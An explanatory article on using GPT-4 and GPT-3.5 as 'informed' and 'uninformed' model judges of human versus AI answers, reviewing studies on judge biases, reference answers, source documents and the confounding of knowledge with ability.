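# Using GPT-4 as an informed judge and GPT-3.5 as an uninformed judge to score AI-generated answers against human answers

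## How the two judges are set up

A model judge is a language model prompted to score an answer or choose between answers. Researchers use model judges mostly for open-ended text, such as explanations, advice and summaries, that an answer key can't grade. This design uses two model judges to compare answers written by people with answers written by another model. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, represents a reader who knows the field, and the weaker GPT-3.5 represents a reader who does not. Both grade the same answers. A researcher then compares their verdicts with those of expert raters, who have training in the field of the question, and those of a crowd panel, a group of paid or volunteer raters recruited without regard to expertise, whose ratings are pooled. The researcher hopes that any disagreement between the two judges reflects how knowledge of the subject affects a verdict.

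This two-judge setup is a design rather than the record of one experiment. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) used both models as judges in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, but called neither of them informed or uninformed. They used model judges because human raters are slow and expensive, and because the older automatic measures, BLEU and ROUGE, score an answer by its similarity to a reference answer (an answer taken as correct), which most open questions don't have.

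To see whether a model could replace human raters, Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on answers to 80 two-part questions. They also used votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote between two anonymous chatbots. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. This raw figure includes agreement by chance, and two raters guessing between two answers would agree half the time. Chance-corrected measures such as Cohen's kappa count only the agreement beyond what chance would produce, given how often each rater uses each label.

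When OpenAI launched GPT-4, it also released software for testing models, with a template for "model-graded evals", and remarked that GPT-4 was surprisingly good at checking its own work. The use of model judges then grew faster than efforts to validate them. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) cites an analysis of text-generation papers in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used a model judge explicitly validated it against human judgment.

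### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo, the version most studies used, to developers in March 2023, at first under the name "ChatGPT API", according to its *GPT-4 API general availability* post. It released the first GPT-4 to some developers that same month and to all developers in July. OpenAI described GPT-3.5 as a "test run" for the training system that later produced GPT-4. GPT-4 did much better on hard material. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5 scored around the bottom 10%, and that GPT-4 scored 40% higher than the latest GPT-3.5 on internal tests of factual accuracy.

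The first GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo had about the same knowledge cut-off. OpenAI said at GPT-4's launch that the vast majority of the model's training data ended in September 2021, and OpenAI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo* page gives September 1, 2021 as that model's cut-off. Any advantage GPT-4 had in knowledge therefore came from retaining more of the text from the same period or using it better, not from an extra year of news.

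OpenAI's *GPT-4* page lists a different cut-off, December 1, 2023. That date can't be right for the versions on the same page, 0314 and 0613, whose names give their dates as March and June 2023, so the launch announcement is more reliable. But GPT-4 Turbo, which followed in autumn 2023, had knowledge of events up to April 2023, according to OpenAI. If a study names its informed judge only as "GPT-4", readers therefore can't tell whether that judge knew more about recent events than the uninformed one.

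Most people can no longer repeat the design with the original models, though some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity for a retired model. According to a user's table in *Deprecation notice* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, OpenAI shut down the first GPT-3.5 Turbo on September 13, 2024, and the first GPT-4 on March 26, 2026. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gave October 23, 2026, as the shutdown date for the last version of GPT-3.5 Turbo (0125) and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 (0613). It recommended replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-4 with GPT-5.6 Sol. By mid-November, neither old model was on OpenAI's list of models awaiting shutdown.

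### Three meanings of "informed"

Here, an informed judge is one that has the knowledge needed to check an answer. An uninformed judge lacks that knowledge and is given only the question and the answers, or the answers alone. The informed judge's knowledge can come from any source, and studies differ in which source they use.

A judge may be informed by knowledge in its weights, which is what it learned in training and can use without being shown anything. GPT-4 is the informed judge in this sense, but the label is relative to GPT-3.5 and depends on the question. For example, both judges are informed about the capital of France, but the first versions of both were uninformed about events in 2022.

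The knowledge may instead come from the prompt, as a source document, a reference answer or a set of notes. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) uses "informed" this way. Three judges of increasing capability each read the same items twice, once with the source and once without it. On 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported, the judges' balanced accuracy (the average of their success rates on the two kinds of claim, where guessing scores 0.5) was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The document made a much larger difference than the choice of judge. The task itself favours this result, since it is hard to tell whether a document supports a claim without seeing the document. Even so, the result shows why the two senses of "informed" need separate names, because any of the three models could be informed or uninformed, depending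 on the prompt.

The third sense of "informed" concerns who wrote the answer, not the subject of the question. In *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content—Until They Know It's AI* (2025), the experimenters told the "informed" participants whether a person or an AI had written the answer. In the two-judge design, nobody tells either judge who wrote which answer.

In AI debate, models argue for competing answers in front of a judge. A 2024 forum post, *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates*, distinguishes debates in which the judge lacks information that the debaters have, usually a passage of text, from debates in which the judge is simply a less capable model than the debaters. Using GPT-3.5 as the uninformed judge and GPT-4 as the informed one resembles the second case at least as much as the first, because the two models differ in more than knowledge.

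### The grading procedure

The researcher starts with a set of questions, each with one answer written by a person and one by a model. The answering model should preferably not be either judge or a closely related model, because judges tend to favour text written by themselves or by similar models, a bias called self-preference.

Next the researcher removes the signs of authorship. *WebGLM* (2023), which used human evaluators to test a question-answering system, stripped the citation marks from four systems' answers, shuffled them together with a human answer and asked the evaluators to rank them all. In the resulting comparisons, WebGLM's answers beat the human ones 43% of the time. The researcher should also remove links, greetings, signatures and phrases such as "as an AI language model". Differences in length and tone remain, because removing them would change the answer. Zheng and colleagues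 had this problem when they tested for self-preference, since they could not easily rephrase one model's answer in another's style without changing its quality.

The judges can use pairwise comparison, in which the judge sees both answers and picks the better one or declares a tie, or single-answer scoring, in which it sees one answer and rates it on a numerical scale. Zheng and colleagues point out that pairwise comparison becomes laborious with many contestants, since the number of pairs grows with the square of their number (10 contestants make 45 pairs, 20 make 190). That isn't a problem here, because one human and one model answer per question make only one pair. They also object that absolute scores are likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes, as it does by design here, so an 8 from GPT-4 may not mean the same thing as an 8 from GPT-3.5. Pairwise comparison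 is therefore the safer choice. If a researcher does use scores, it makes more sense to compare the gap between the human and model answers under each judge than the scores themselves.

The prompt tells the judge what to look for. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) prints a typical prompt for pairwise comparison. It tells the model to act as an impartial judge and consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, without being swayed by the order of the answers, their length or the assistants' names. The model must give an explanation first, then a verdict of A, B, or C for a tie, in a fixed format so that a program can collect it. *TrustJudge* (2025) has a similar prompt for scoring single answers, but it asks for a number from 1 to 5. Either prompt can also include a rubric, which is a written set of criteria for each score.

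A prompt about general quality is poorly suited to studying the effect of a judge's knowledge. Accuracy is only one of its six factors, so a judge can prefer a wrong answer because it is fuller or better organised. *TrustJudge* also has a pairwise prompt for factual accuracy alone, which covers whether the information is correct, whether the claims can be verified, and whether there are errors. With a prompt like this, the informed judge's knowledge can affect its choice. Both judges must get the same prompt, or the comparison between them is invalid.

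The researcher runs every comparison twice, swapping the answers the second time, because a judge may favour one position even when told to ignore the order. Zheng and colleagues measured this effect by having GPT-3.5 answer each opening question twice and asking the judges to compare the two very similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave a consistent result in 65.0% of cases and GPT-3.5 in only 46.2%. GPT-3.5 favoured whichever answer came first in 50.0% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 30.0%. The test was deliberately hard, because even a person would struggle to separate some of the pairs, and a human answer and a model answer usually differ more. The gap between the judges still matters here, because a difference in position bias could be mistaken for a difference in knowledge.

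To handle inconsistent verdicts conservatively, Zheng and colleagues declared an answer the winner only if the judge preferred it in both orders, and otherwise recorded a tie. Assigning positions at random is cheaper, but it relies on the effect of position cancelling out over many questions and leaves each single verdict unreliable. They also added three worked judgments to the prompt, which raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5% but quadrupled the cost. They cautioned that greater consistency might not mean greater accuracy.

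A language model usually picks its words with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different verdicts on different runs. Running the prompt several times in each order lets the researcher distinguish this randomness from the effect of answer order. If the verdict varies within one order, the judge has little preference between the two answers. If it stays the same within each order but changes when the answers are swapped, it depends on their order.

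The last step is to calculate a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one side's answer. One can either drop ties and divide the model's wins by the number of decided comparisons, or keep ties and count each as half a win for each side.

### An invented item

The following question, answers and verdicts are invented. The question is why bread goes stale faster in the refrigerator. A person explains in two sentences that the starch in bread hardens as it recrystallises, which happens fastest a little above freezing, so it is better to freeze the loaf. A model's longer, smoother answer is that the refrigerator's dry air draws water out of the bread and that a tight wrapping will keep it soft. The model's answer is wrong, because a well-wrapped loaf also goes stale in the refrigerator, but it sounds right to anyone who does not know about the starch.

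| Judge | Answer shown first | Verdict | Answer picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | human | A | human |
| GPT-4 | model | B | human |
| GPT-3.5 | human | A | human |
| GPT-3.5 | model | A | model |

GPT-4 picks the human answer in both orders, so the human answer wins. GPT-3.5 picks whichever answer comes first, so the item counts as a tie. If the researcher had shown only the order with the human answer first, the two judges would have seemed equally knowledgeable, and with only the other order, GPT-3.5 would have seemed to be fooled by the wrong answer. Neither conclusion is justified. GPT-3.5 would have to pick the model's answer in both orders to suggest that it missed the error, and even then it might have picked that answer only because it was longer.

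Suppose the study has 100 such questions, again with invented totals. GPT-4 prefers the human answer 52 times and the model answer 30 times, with 18 ties. GPT-3.5 prefers the human answer 20 times and the model answer 35 times, with 45 ties. If ties are dropped, the model's win rate is 30/82, or 37%, under GPT-4 and 35/55, or 64%, under GPT-3.5, a gap of 27 points. If ties count as half a win, the rates are 39% and 57.5%, a gap of 18.5 points. The size of the measured "effect of knowledge" therefore depends on how ties are treated, and the less consistent judge produces more of them. Such a study should report each judge's number of ties alongside the win rates.

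### How much the design of the judge matters

In October 2026, Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested whether newer models are less sensitive than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to how someone sets them up. They used ten current models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. They gave the judges two kinds of task and prompts of three lengths, from a bare instruction to detailed principles with examples.

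In the first task, the judges rated just over 500 sentences for sentiment and a similar number for toxicity on four numerical scales, and their ratings were compared with the average ratings of 10 to 15 people per sentence. The judges' ratings were close to people's, differing by 0.11 points on average on a scale from 1 to 7. Most design choices had little effect on the results. The exception was a scale from −3 to 3, on which the judges rated sentences as more toxic than people did, probably because zero reads as "neutral" rather than as the middle of the range. Changing the scale alone could shift a toxicity judge's ratings by as much as 0.93 points. Finer scales (0 to 1 in decimals, or 0 to 100) did slightly better than coarse ones. No model was best in every set-up. GLM-5.3, for example, ranked first in four of the toxicity set-ups and ninth in two others.

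The second task is closer to grading answers. Each judge received a question from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, along with Gemini 3.1 Pro's answer and the verified correct answer, and marked Gemini's answer right or wrong. Average accuracy over 600 items was 96.5%, and it barely varied with the prompt or how much the judge reasoned before its verdict. The prompt did affect the type of error: 81.3% of errors were wrong answers accepted under the shortest prompt, compared with 52.4% under the longest. Changing the model affected the type of error even more. On the 124 items where at least 90% of the set-ups, but not all, agreed, GPT-5.5 erred only by rejecting correct answers, while Gemini 3.7 Flash erred only by accepting wrong ones. Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors may reflect something similar to self-preference, since another Gemini model wrote the answers. On the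 47 most disputed items, two judges that differed only in the model gave opposite verdicts 36.5% of the time.

The accuracy figure should be discounted somewhat because, for 553 of the 600 items, Vaugrante and Hagendorff treated any verdict shared by at least 90% of the judge set-ups as the truth. A mistake that nearly all judges made would therefore count as correct. The judges were also informed through the prompt, which gave them the right answer, so the result is little evidence of how well they would judge from the knowledge in their weights. The findings on leniency and on disagreement between models are more reliable, at least as comparisons between judges.

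Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend combining two or three models and taking the average or the majority vote. In their rating tasks, combining three models cut the average deviation from human ratings by more than a third. Averaging GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 would erase the difference that the two-judge design is meant to measure. But combining models within each role would help. With two or three strong models as informed judges and two or three weak ones as uninformed judges, a gap between the groups would depend less on any single model.

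## Whether the pairing measures knowledge or ability

The main weakness of the two-judge design is that GPT-4, besides knowing more than GPT-3.5, reasons better, follows instructions more reliably and was trained differently. Suppose GPT-4 prefers the human answers and GPT-3.5 prefers the AI-generated ones. GPT-4's knowledge of the subject could explain the disagreement, but so could its more careful checking of each argument, or GPT-3.5's failure to follow part of the prompt. A single comparison can't separate these causes because they change together, a problem statisticians call confounding.

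GPT-4 knows more than GPT-3.5. Zheng and colleagues list scores of 86.4 for GPT-4 and 70.0 for GPT-3.5 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and professional subjects. But some of their other tests show large differences that have little to do with knowledge. In one, they padded 23 answers that contained a numbered list by adding a reworded copy of the list before the original. GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version in 21 cases, and GPT-4 in 2. One answer explained how cells turn DNA into RNA and RNA into protein. GPT-3.5 called the padded version "more detailed and accurate", but both versions made the same claims, so knowing more biology could not help a judge choose between them.

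The wording of the prompt also affects the two models differently. When Zheng and colleagues asked for two scores instead of a verdict, GPT-3.5's consistency between the two answer orders rose to 55.0%, while GPT-4's fell to 51.2%, making the supposedly weaker judge the more consistent one. A gap between the judges may therefore partly reflect which model the prompt suits better.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 against human raters

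Zheng and colleagues (2023) made an early head-to-head comparison of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 as judges, using a question set called MT-Bench. The human raters, mostly graduate students, came from more than ten universities and received $20 for judging 20 questions. They could skip up to five questions, and for some, such as mathematics, they could look at a reference solution. Zheng and colleagues call them experts because they were more skilled than average crowd workers, which is a looser standard than training in the field of each question.

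On the opening questions, GPT-4 agreed with a rater 85% of the time when ties were left out, while two raters agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. GPT-4 could have this small lead without judging better than people, because a judge that always sides with the majority will match individual raters more often than they match each other. For example, if three raters vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs of raters agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three raters. Individual raters agreed with the majority vote 90% of the time without ties, which is a fairer ceiling for GPT-4's 85%.

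For GPT-3.5, the comparison with people comes from a different set, about 3,000 votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 judged the same votes.

| Chatbot Arena votes | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people, ties included | 64% | 54% |
| Agreement with people, ties excluded | 87% | 83% |
| Comparisons with no tie from judge or person | 1,944 of 3,066 | 1,567 of 3,061 |

GPT-3.5 trails GPT-4 in agreement with people by ten points when ties are counted but by only four when they are excluded, because it produced many more ties, which include its inconsistent verdicts. GPT-4 made decisions that matched a person's in roughly 1,690 comparisons, and GPT-3.5 did so in roughly 1,300. If GPT-3.5 had decided as many comparisons as GPT-4 and kept its 83% agreement, it would have matched people about 1,610 times, closing around four-fifths of the gap. This estimate is too high if,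 as seems likely, the pairs GPT-3.5 left undecided were harder to judge. Even so, much of its apparent inferiority came from indecision and position bias.

When GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both reached a decision, they picked the same answer 94% of the time. They gave opposite verdicts in about 110 of some 3,000 comparisons, so GPT-4's extra knowledge rarely, if ever, reversed a verdict on these questions. However, the comparisons involved everyday requests to chatbots, and both answers came from models. The two judges might disagree more often on specialist questions where a human wrote one of the answers.

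### The two-by-two design

The remedy is to vary the model and the material separately. A weaker and a stronger model each grade the same answers twice, once with the material needed to check them and once without it. This gives four scores, which could be accuracy, agreement with experts or a win rate. Call them W0 and W1 for the weaker model without and with the material, and S0 and S1 for the stronger model. The effects are then:

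- effect of the material = the average of (W1 − W0) and (S1 − S0)
- effect of the model = the average of (S0 − W0) and (S1 − W1)
- interaction = (S1 − S0) − (W1 − W0)

The interaction is how much more the stronger model gains from the material than the weaker one does. The original pairing of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 measures only the difference between the models without the material (S0 − W0). A study that gives the material only to GPT-4 measures S1 − W0, which adds the material's effect on GPT-4 to that difference.

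The interaction also helps separate knowledge in the weights from other abilities. If GPT-4 leads only because it learned more facts in training, then showing both judges those facts should close the gap, so S1 would equal W1 and the interaction would be negative. If the lead remains or grows, GPT-4 must be better at using what it reads. This test works only if the material contains everything a judge needs, because otherwise GPT-4 could still draw on facts that GPT-3.5 lacks.

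### The same judge with and without the source

In October 2026, Nitish Kumar, Prateik Pothuneedi and Greg Bandak of the company Hosho ran an experiment for *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* in which they kept each judge's model and instructions the same and changed only the material in its prompt. They used seven public datasets covering question answering, summaries, translation, instruction following and arithmetic. Most runs used Gemini 2.5 Flash. On two datasets they also used Claude Haiku 4.5 and the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, so the effect of changing the model can be compared with the effect of changing the material.

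An error can be impossible to detect without the source, however much general knowledge the judge has. In one example, a user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house, and a system replied that its retrieved passages did not give enough information to say. The judge found nothing wrong in three separate runs when it saw only this reply. When it also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

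On the 1,100 labelled claims from the LLM-AggreFact dataset, the choice of judge changed balanced accuracy by at most 0.022. The least accurate informed judge still beat the most accurate uninformed one by 0.187, more than eight times that difference. Gemini had the highest balanced accuracy with the document, 0.795, even though Opus cost 10 to 17 times as much.

The other dataset, RAGTruth, gives a less lopsided result. It contains answers in which people have marked the errors. The score here is F1, which combines the share of errors a judge finds with the share of its complaints that are correct. The cheapest and most capable judges make a two-by-two table:

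| Judge | Without source | With source | Gain from source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.193 | 0.336 | 0.143 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.217 | 0.476 | 0.259 |
| Opus's lead | 0.024 | 0.140 | 0.116 |

The source still matters more than the model, with an average effect of 0.201 compared with 0.082. But the interaction between them is 0.116, which is larger than the model's average effect. Opus was barely better than Gemini without the source and much better with it. A study that compared only an informed Opus with an uninformed Gemini would find a gap of 0.283. The source accounts for 0.143 of that gap if its effect is measured with Gemini, or 0.259 if it is measured with Opus.

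The effect of the source on Opus's lead also depends on the measure. The team calculated each judge's recall on the same answers, meaning the share of marked errors it found. A small language model matched the judges' complaints to the errors. With the source, Gemini's recall rose from 0.610 to 0.924 and Opus's from 0.788 to 0.969, so Opus's lead shrank from 0.178 to 0.045. Both judges were then close to the maximum, which left Opus little room to improve. A judge can also raise its recall by complaining about everything, and uninformed judges flagged 73% to 80% of the text in answers that contained no errors. F1 is the better guide here because it penalises false alarms.

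These results support the claim that the source matters more than the choice among these three judges, but they don't show that ability never matters. The models are all recent, and *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* describes the flat scores of the uninformed judges as a plateau over a narrow range. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may differ more in ability. The benefit of the source also varied by task. Seeing the source raised balanced accuracy by 0.207 on short factual questions, but only by 0.025 on dialogue (from 0.614 to 0.639) and by 0.011 on summaries of long documents (from 0.689 to 0.700). On two sets of translations out of English, the share of errors that judges found fell by 7 to 11 percentage points when they saw the original text.

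#### Wrong sources, references and short extracts

Merely having a document in the prompt can change a judge's behaviour. To test this, the team gave the judge a source that belonged to another question. It found more of the marked errors, with recall rising from 0.607 to 0.761, but its false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. With the correct source, recall was 0.923 and there were 7.5 false alarms per error-free answer. A two-by-two study should therefore include a condition with an irrelevant document of similar length. Without one, a researcher who looks only at recall could mistake a greater tendency to flag errors for knowledge.

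Giving the judge a correct reference answer along with the source can also make it less accurate. On a set of news summaries, seeing the article raised the judge's balanced accuracy from 0.565 to 0.769, but adding a human-written reference summary lowered it to 0.618. With the reference added, the judge wrongly flagged 70% of correct sentences, up from 31%, and lost 82% of the precision it had gained from the article. With the reference alone, its balanced accuracy was 0.552, no better than with no material. This is probably because an article can have many good summaries, and the judge treated true sentences as unsupported when the reference left them out.

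The opposite happened with questions that have a single right answer, where the reference alone brought balanced accuracy to 0.919, compared with 0.852 for the supporting text and 0.645 for neither. Part of that advantage exists because a correct answer repeats the reference. The summary result is the more relevant warning for explanations and advice, where two good answers may have little in common.

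The judge kept 98% of its recall (0.908 compared with 0.927) when it was given only the three sentences nearest to each claim, which made up 11% of the source text. False alarms rose slightly, from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. Hiding the true source among ten irrelevant documents lowered recall by about five points. A researcher could therefore give GPT-3.5 short extracts instead of the full source, provided there is a reliable way to find the right sentences.

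#### Acting on the verdicts

The team also had models revise their own answers using a judge's criticism. This test shows more clearly than comparing verdicts with labels that information alone is not enough. On 300 factual questions, criticism from an uninformed judge lowered the share of correct answers by 3.7 points when the judge was Gemini and by 7.3 when it was Haiku. When the judges had the supporting text, Haiku's criticism raised the share by 15.7 points, but Gemini's raised it by only 1.3, within the noise. On arithmetic problems, when the judges could see the problem, Haiku's criticism improved the solutions by 5.7 points, while Gemini's still made them 2.0 points worse, again within the noise. Both judges had the same information, so the difference must come from how well they used it.

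#### The failed predictions

The three researchers drew their predictions from cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves, and wrote them down before the relevant runs. Of the 81 prediction clauses they tested, 32 met their thresholds and 50 went in the predicted direction. Most of the numerical predictions derived from the theory failed, but the broad contrast between informed and uninformed judges mostly held, so the measurements deserve more confidence than the theory. The researchers stored the predictions in a private repository without an outside timestamp, so nobody else can confirm when they were made.

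An uninformed judge's balanced accuracy rose from 0.645 to 0.790 when it saw an answer without the question, though the team had expected it to fall. The judge wrongly flagged 54% of correct answers when it saw the question, compared with 20% when it saw the answer alone. The team suggests that the question led the judge to form its own belief about the answer and then reject anything that differed. This explanation is uncertain because the two prompts also differed in wording. If it is right, a judge with partial knowledge of a subject in its weights can do worse than one that relies on the text it is given.

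### Weak judges with good references

A reference written by an expert can make up for a weaker judge model. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 160 questions on business and finance. Financial professionals wrote the questions and the reference answers, spending about an hour on each pair. The researchers added 40 corrected mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench and collected 1,200 answers from six models. Three annotators marked each answer, with the same financial professionals marking the finance questions. An answer with any mistake counted as wrong. The researchers dropped the 14% of cases where the annotators reached no clear verdict.

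Five of the six models then served as judges. Each graded the answers with no reference, with its own answer as the reference and with the human reference. Every judge agreed more closely with the experts when it had the human reference, both in pairwise comparisons and when marking single answers. Qwen 2.5 7B could do better with human references than the much larger GPT-4o did without them, although GPT-4o had answered 68.1% of the finance questions correctly and Qwen only 46.3%. In the terms of the two-by-two design, W1 was higher than S0, so the reference improved the weak judge's grading by more than the gap between the two judges without it.

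A strong judge did badly with poor references. On questions that GPT-4o could not answer, its agreement in pairwise comparison, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement), fell from 0.86 to 0.16 when it used its own answers as references. Krumdick and colleagues also edited some human references to make them wrong while keeping their style. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, overall kappa was 0.69 with human references, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with the wrong ones. A wrong reference was therefore worse than none, at least for judges that follow it; some judges disregard a reference that conflicts with what they learned in training.

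In early work with GPT-4, MT-Bench supplied reference answers that GPT-4 had written for the mathematics and reasoning questions. Krumdick and colleagues checked all 40 answers and found that 15 were wrong or had invalid reasoning, so a judge that relied on them was not reliably informed.

The advantage of human references is probably somewhat overstated, because the annotators saw the same references when they marked the answers. A judge that followed a reference would tend to agree with annotators who also followed it. The sharp drop on questions that GPT-4o could not answer is harder to dismiss. It also suggests a check that needs no extra material. A researcher can have each judge answer the questions, have experts mark those answers, and report the judge's verdicts separately for the questions it got right and wrong.

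### Answering a question and grading an answer

Such a check assumes that a model which can answer a question can also grade answers to it. *The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested that assumption on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In December 2023, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 (a preview of GPT-4 Turbo) and Google's PaLM-2 answered 905 trivia questions and then graded other models' answers without a reference. GPT-4 answered 88% correctly and GPT-3.5 answered 79%. As graders, they were right 80% and 62% of the time on average, so the gap between them was twice as large in grading as in answering.

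Most of that extra gap came from grading Vicuna-13b, a weaker open model, where GPT-4 led GPT-3.5 by 31 points (64% to 33%). In grading PaLM-2, GPT-4 led by 10 points, about the same as its lead in answering the questions. Vicuna's answers were often untidy and went on to invent new questions. GPT-3.5's trouble with them looks more like a failure to apply the grading instructions than a lack of trivia knowledge.

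The clearest evidence comes from questions that each judge had answered correctly. From the counts that Oh and colleagues give, GPT-3.5 graded 23% of the answers to these questions wrongly and GPT-4 graded 21% wrongly, which is nearly the same. The kinds of error were very different:

| On questions the judge had answered correctly | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers it accepted | 118 of 578 (20%) | 221 of 323 (68%) |
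| Correct answers it rejected | 356 of 1,658 (21%) | 228 of 1,589 (14%) |

GPT-3.5 accepted wrong answers more than three times as often as GPT-4, even though each judge had shown that it could answer the questions correctly. The two sets of questions were not identical, and the counts leave out answers that the judge declined to classify. Still, a difference this large is very unlikely to be a difference in knowledge, and the two-judge design could not distinguish it from one.

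GPT-4 also made mistakes when grading questions it could answer. It correctly said that the actor Nigel Hawthorne was born in Coventry, but marked "Coventry" as incorrect when another model gave that answer. Zheng and colleagues had found a similar problem in mathematics. GPT-4 correctly calculated the total price of ten books as $280, but when it graded an answer of $295, it added $100, $90 and $90 and got $295. In 20 trials on ten mathematics questions, it accepted a wrong answer 14 times with the ordinary prompt, 6 times when told to solve the problem first, and 3 times when it solved the problem separately and then saw its own solution as a reference. Its weights were the same throughout, so the improvement came from better use of its knowledge.

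The judges also accepted most correct answers to questions they had got wrong themselves. Oh and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted 35 of 45 such answers and GPT-3.5 accepted 118 of 161. Recognising a right answer may be easier than recalling it, as people find in multiple-choice exams. But a judge that accepts most answers, right or wrong, would produce the same figures, and GPT-3.5's record with wrong answers makes that explanation plausible. The judges rarely chose the "I don't know" option, so researchers can't rely on it to identify an uninformed judge.

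Later work finds that answering ability limits grading ability but doesn't guarantee it. In *S2J* (2025), models that solved more problems also judged solutions better. When the prompt included the correct answer, all the models judged about equally well, as one would expect if the stronger judges' lead came from knowing the answer or working it out. In the RAGTruth result, by contrast, providing the source widened the gap, probably because a judge has to search and interpret a source but only has to match an answer key. The models in *S2J* also often misjudged solutions to problems they could solve. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) sets out a way to measure the link between answering and grading. For each question, the researcher records whether the judge answers correctly and whether it grades another model's answer correctly, then calculates the correlation between the two.

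Knowledge may predict judging ability even less when the standard is a matter of definition. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) compared models' scores on general tests such as MMLU with their ability to judge whether answers were safe. Across three datasets, no score consistently predicted how well a model judged. Some models gave safe answers but were poor judges of safety, and others did the opposite.

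### Information gaps and ability gaps in debate

Research on AI debate separates information gaps, where the judge lacks a text that the debaters have, from ability gaps. According to *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates*, two earlier studies from 2024 found that debate helped judges with an information gap but not those with an ability gap, and neither study trained its judges. The post's own experiment used 1,000 difficult exam questions, each reduced to two options. After training on 500 debates, GPT-3.5 was correct 73.2% of the time when GPT-4o argued both sides, compared with 69.2% for a version trained on the same questions without debates. Letting each debater pick the best of four drafts raised the figure to 75.2%. Without training, GPT-3.5 never beat the 69.2% baseline, whichever model debated. GPT-3.5 evidently needed training before the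 arguments helped it, so a researcher who only adds a document to its prompt can't assume that it will use the document well.

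## What happens when a judge is given references, sources or rubrics

Besides source documents, researchers can give a judge a reference answer, a critique of the answer being judged, a rubric or a policy. Comparing an answer with a reference is usually easy, but applying a long policy to one case can take several steps of reasoning. A judge may also ignore the material or apply it too strictly.

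### Reference answers

Here the judge's prompt contains the question, the answer under review and the reference. The judge should accept what agrees with the reference and reject what contradicts it.

References often improve grading even when a task has no single right answer. *RAVEL* (2026) had 36 people with backgrounds in writing score model-written texts from 1 to 5, then checked whether a model judge preferred the same text in each pair. The judge agreed with the human raters on 88% to 92% of pairs when its prompt included a reference text, and on 56% to 72% when it didn't, depending on the writing task.

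The wording of the prompt affects how much a reference helps. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) tested 11 open-source models as judges on five datasets. Their average accuracy was 72.3% with a standard prompt and 74.0% with a version that included a reference. A new prompt that tied the verdict more closely to the reference did significantly better than both and raised the average agreement between pairs of judges from 76.6% to 81.4%.

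These results seem to conflict with *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, in which a reference summary made a judge worse at finding unsupported sentences. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* concluded that a reference helps when it is the only acceptable answer and harms when it is one of many. The *RAVEL* result suggests that a reference does not always harm when other answers are acceptable, probably because a judge comparing two texts can use it as an example of good writing rather than as a complete list of what is true.

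#### When the judge disagrees with the reference

A judge that knows the subject may overrule the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing correct references with wrong ones for about 3,450 questions from four datasets. For each question, GPT-4o wrote one answer to match the original reference and another to match the swapped one. A random swap used another answer of the same type from the same dataset, such as a different number or a different person's name. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a wrong answer that sounded reasonable. The researchers kept only swaps that conflicted with the judges' own answers.

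Each of 13 judges then graded both answers against both references. One question asked how many University of California campuses there are. If the reference says 10, the judge should accept "10" and reject "126". If the reference says 126, it should do the reverse, even though 126 is wrong. Lee and colleagues calculated accuracy separately for the original and the swapped references:

accuracy = (M + R) / 2N

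Here N is the number of questions, M is the number of matching answers the judge accepts, and R is the number of non-matching answers it rejects. A judge that rejected everything would score 50%. The following results are for random swaps on SciQ, a set of science questions.

| Judge | Original reference | Swapped reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |
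| Qwen-3-4B | 99.1% | 54.7% |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning version | 98.3% | 58.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |

GPT-4o scored 49.8% because it rejected most answers, not because it was guessing. It accepted only 14.0% of the answers that matched the swapped reference, apparently because they contradicted what it had learned in training, and correctly rejected 85.5% of those that did not match. The small reasoning version of Qwen made the opposite error. It accepted 92.7% of the matching answers, but also 76.0% of the true answers that contradicted the reference. GPT-5 accepted 98.8% of the matching answers and rejected 91.8% of the others.

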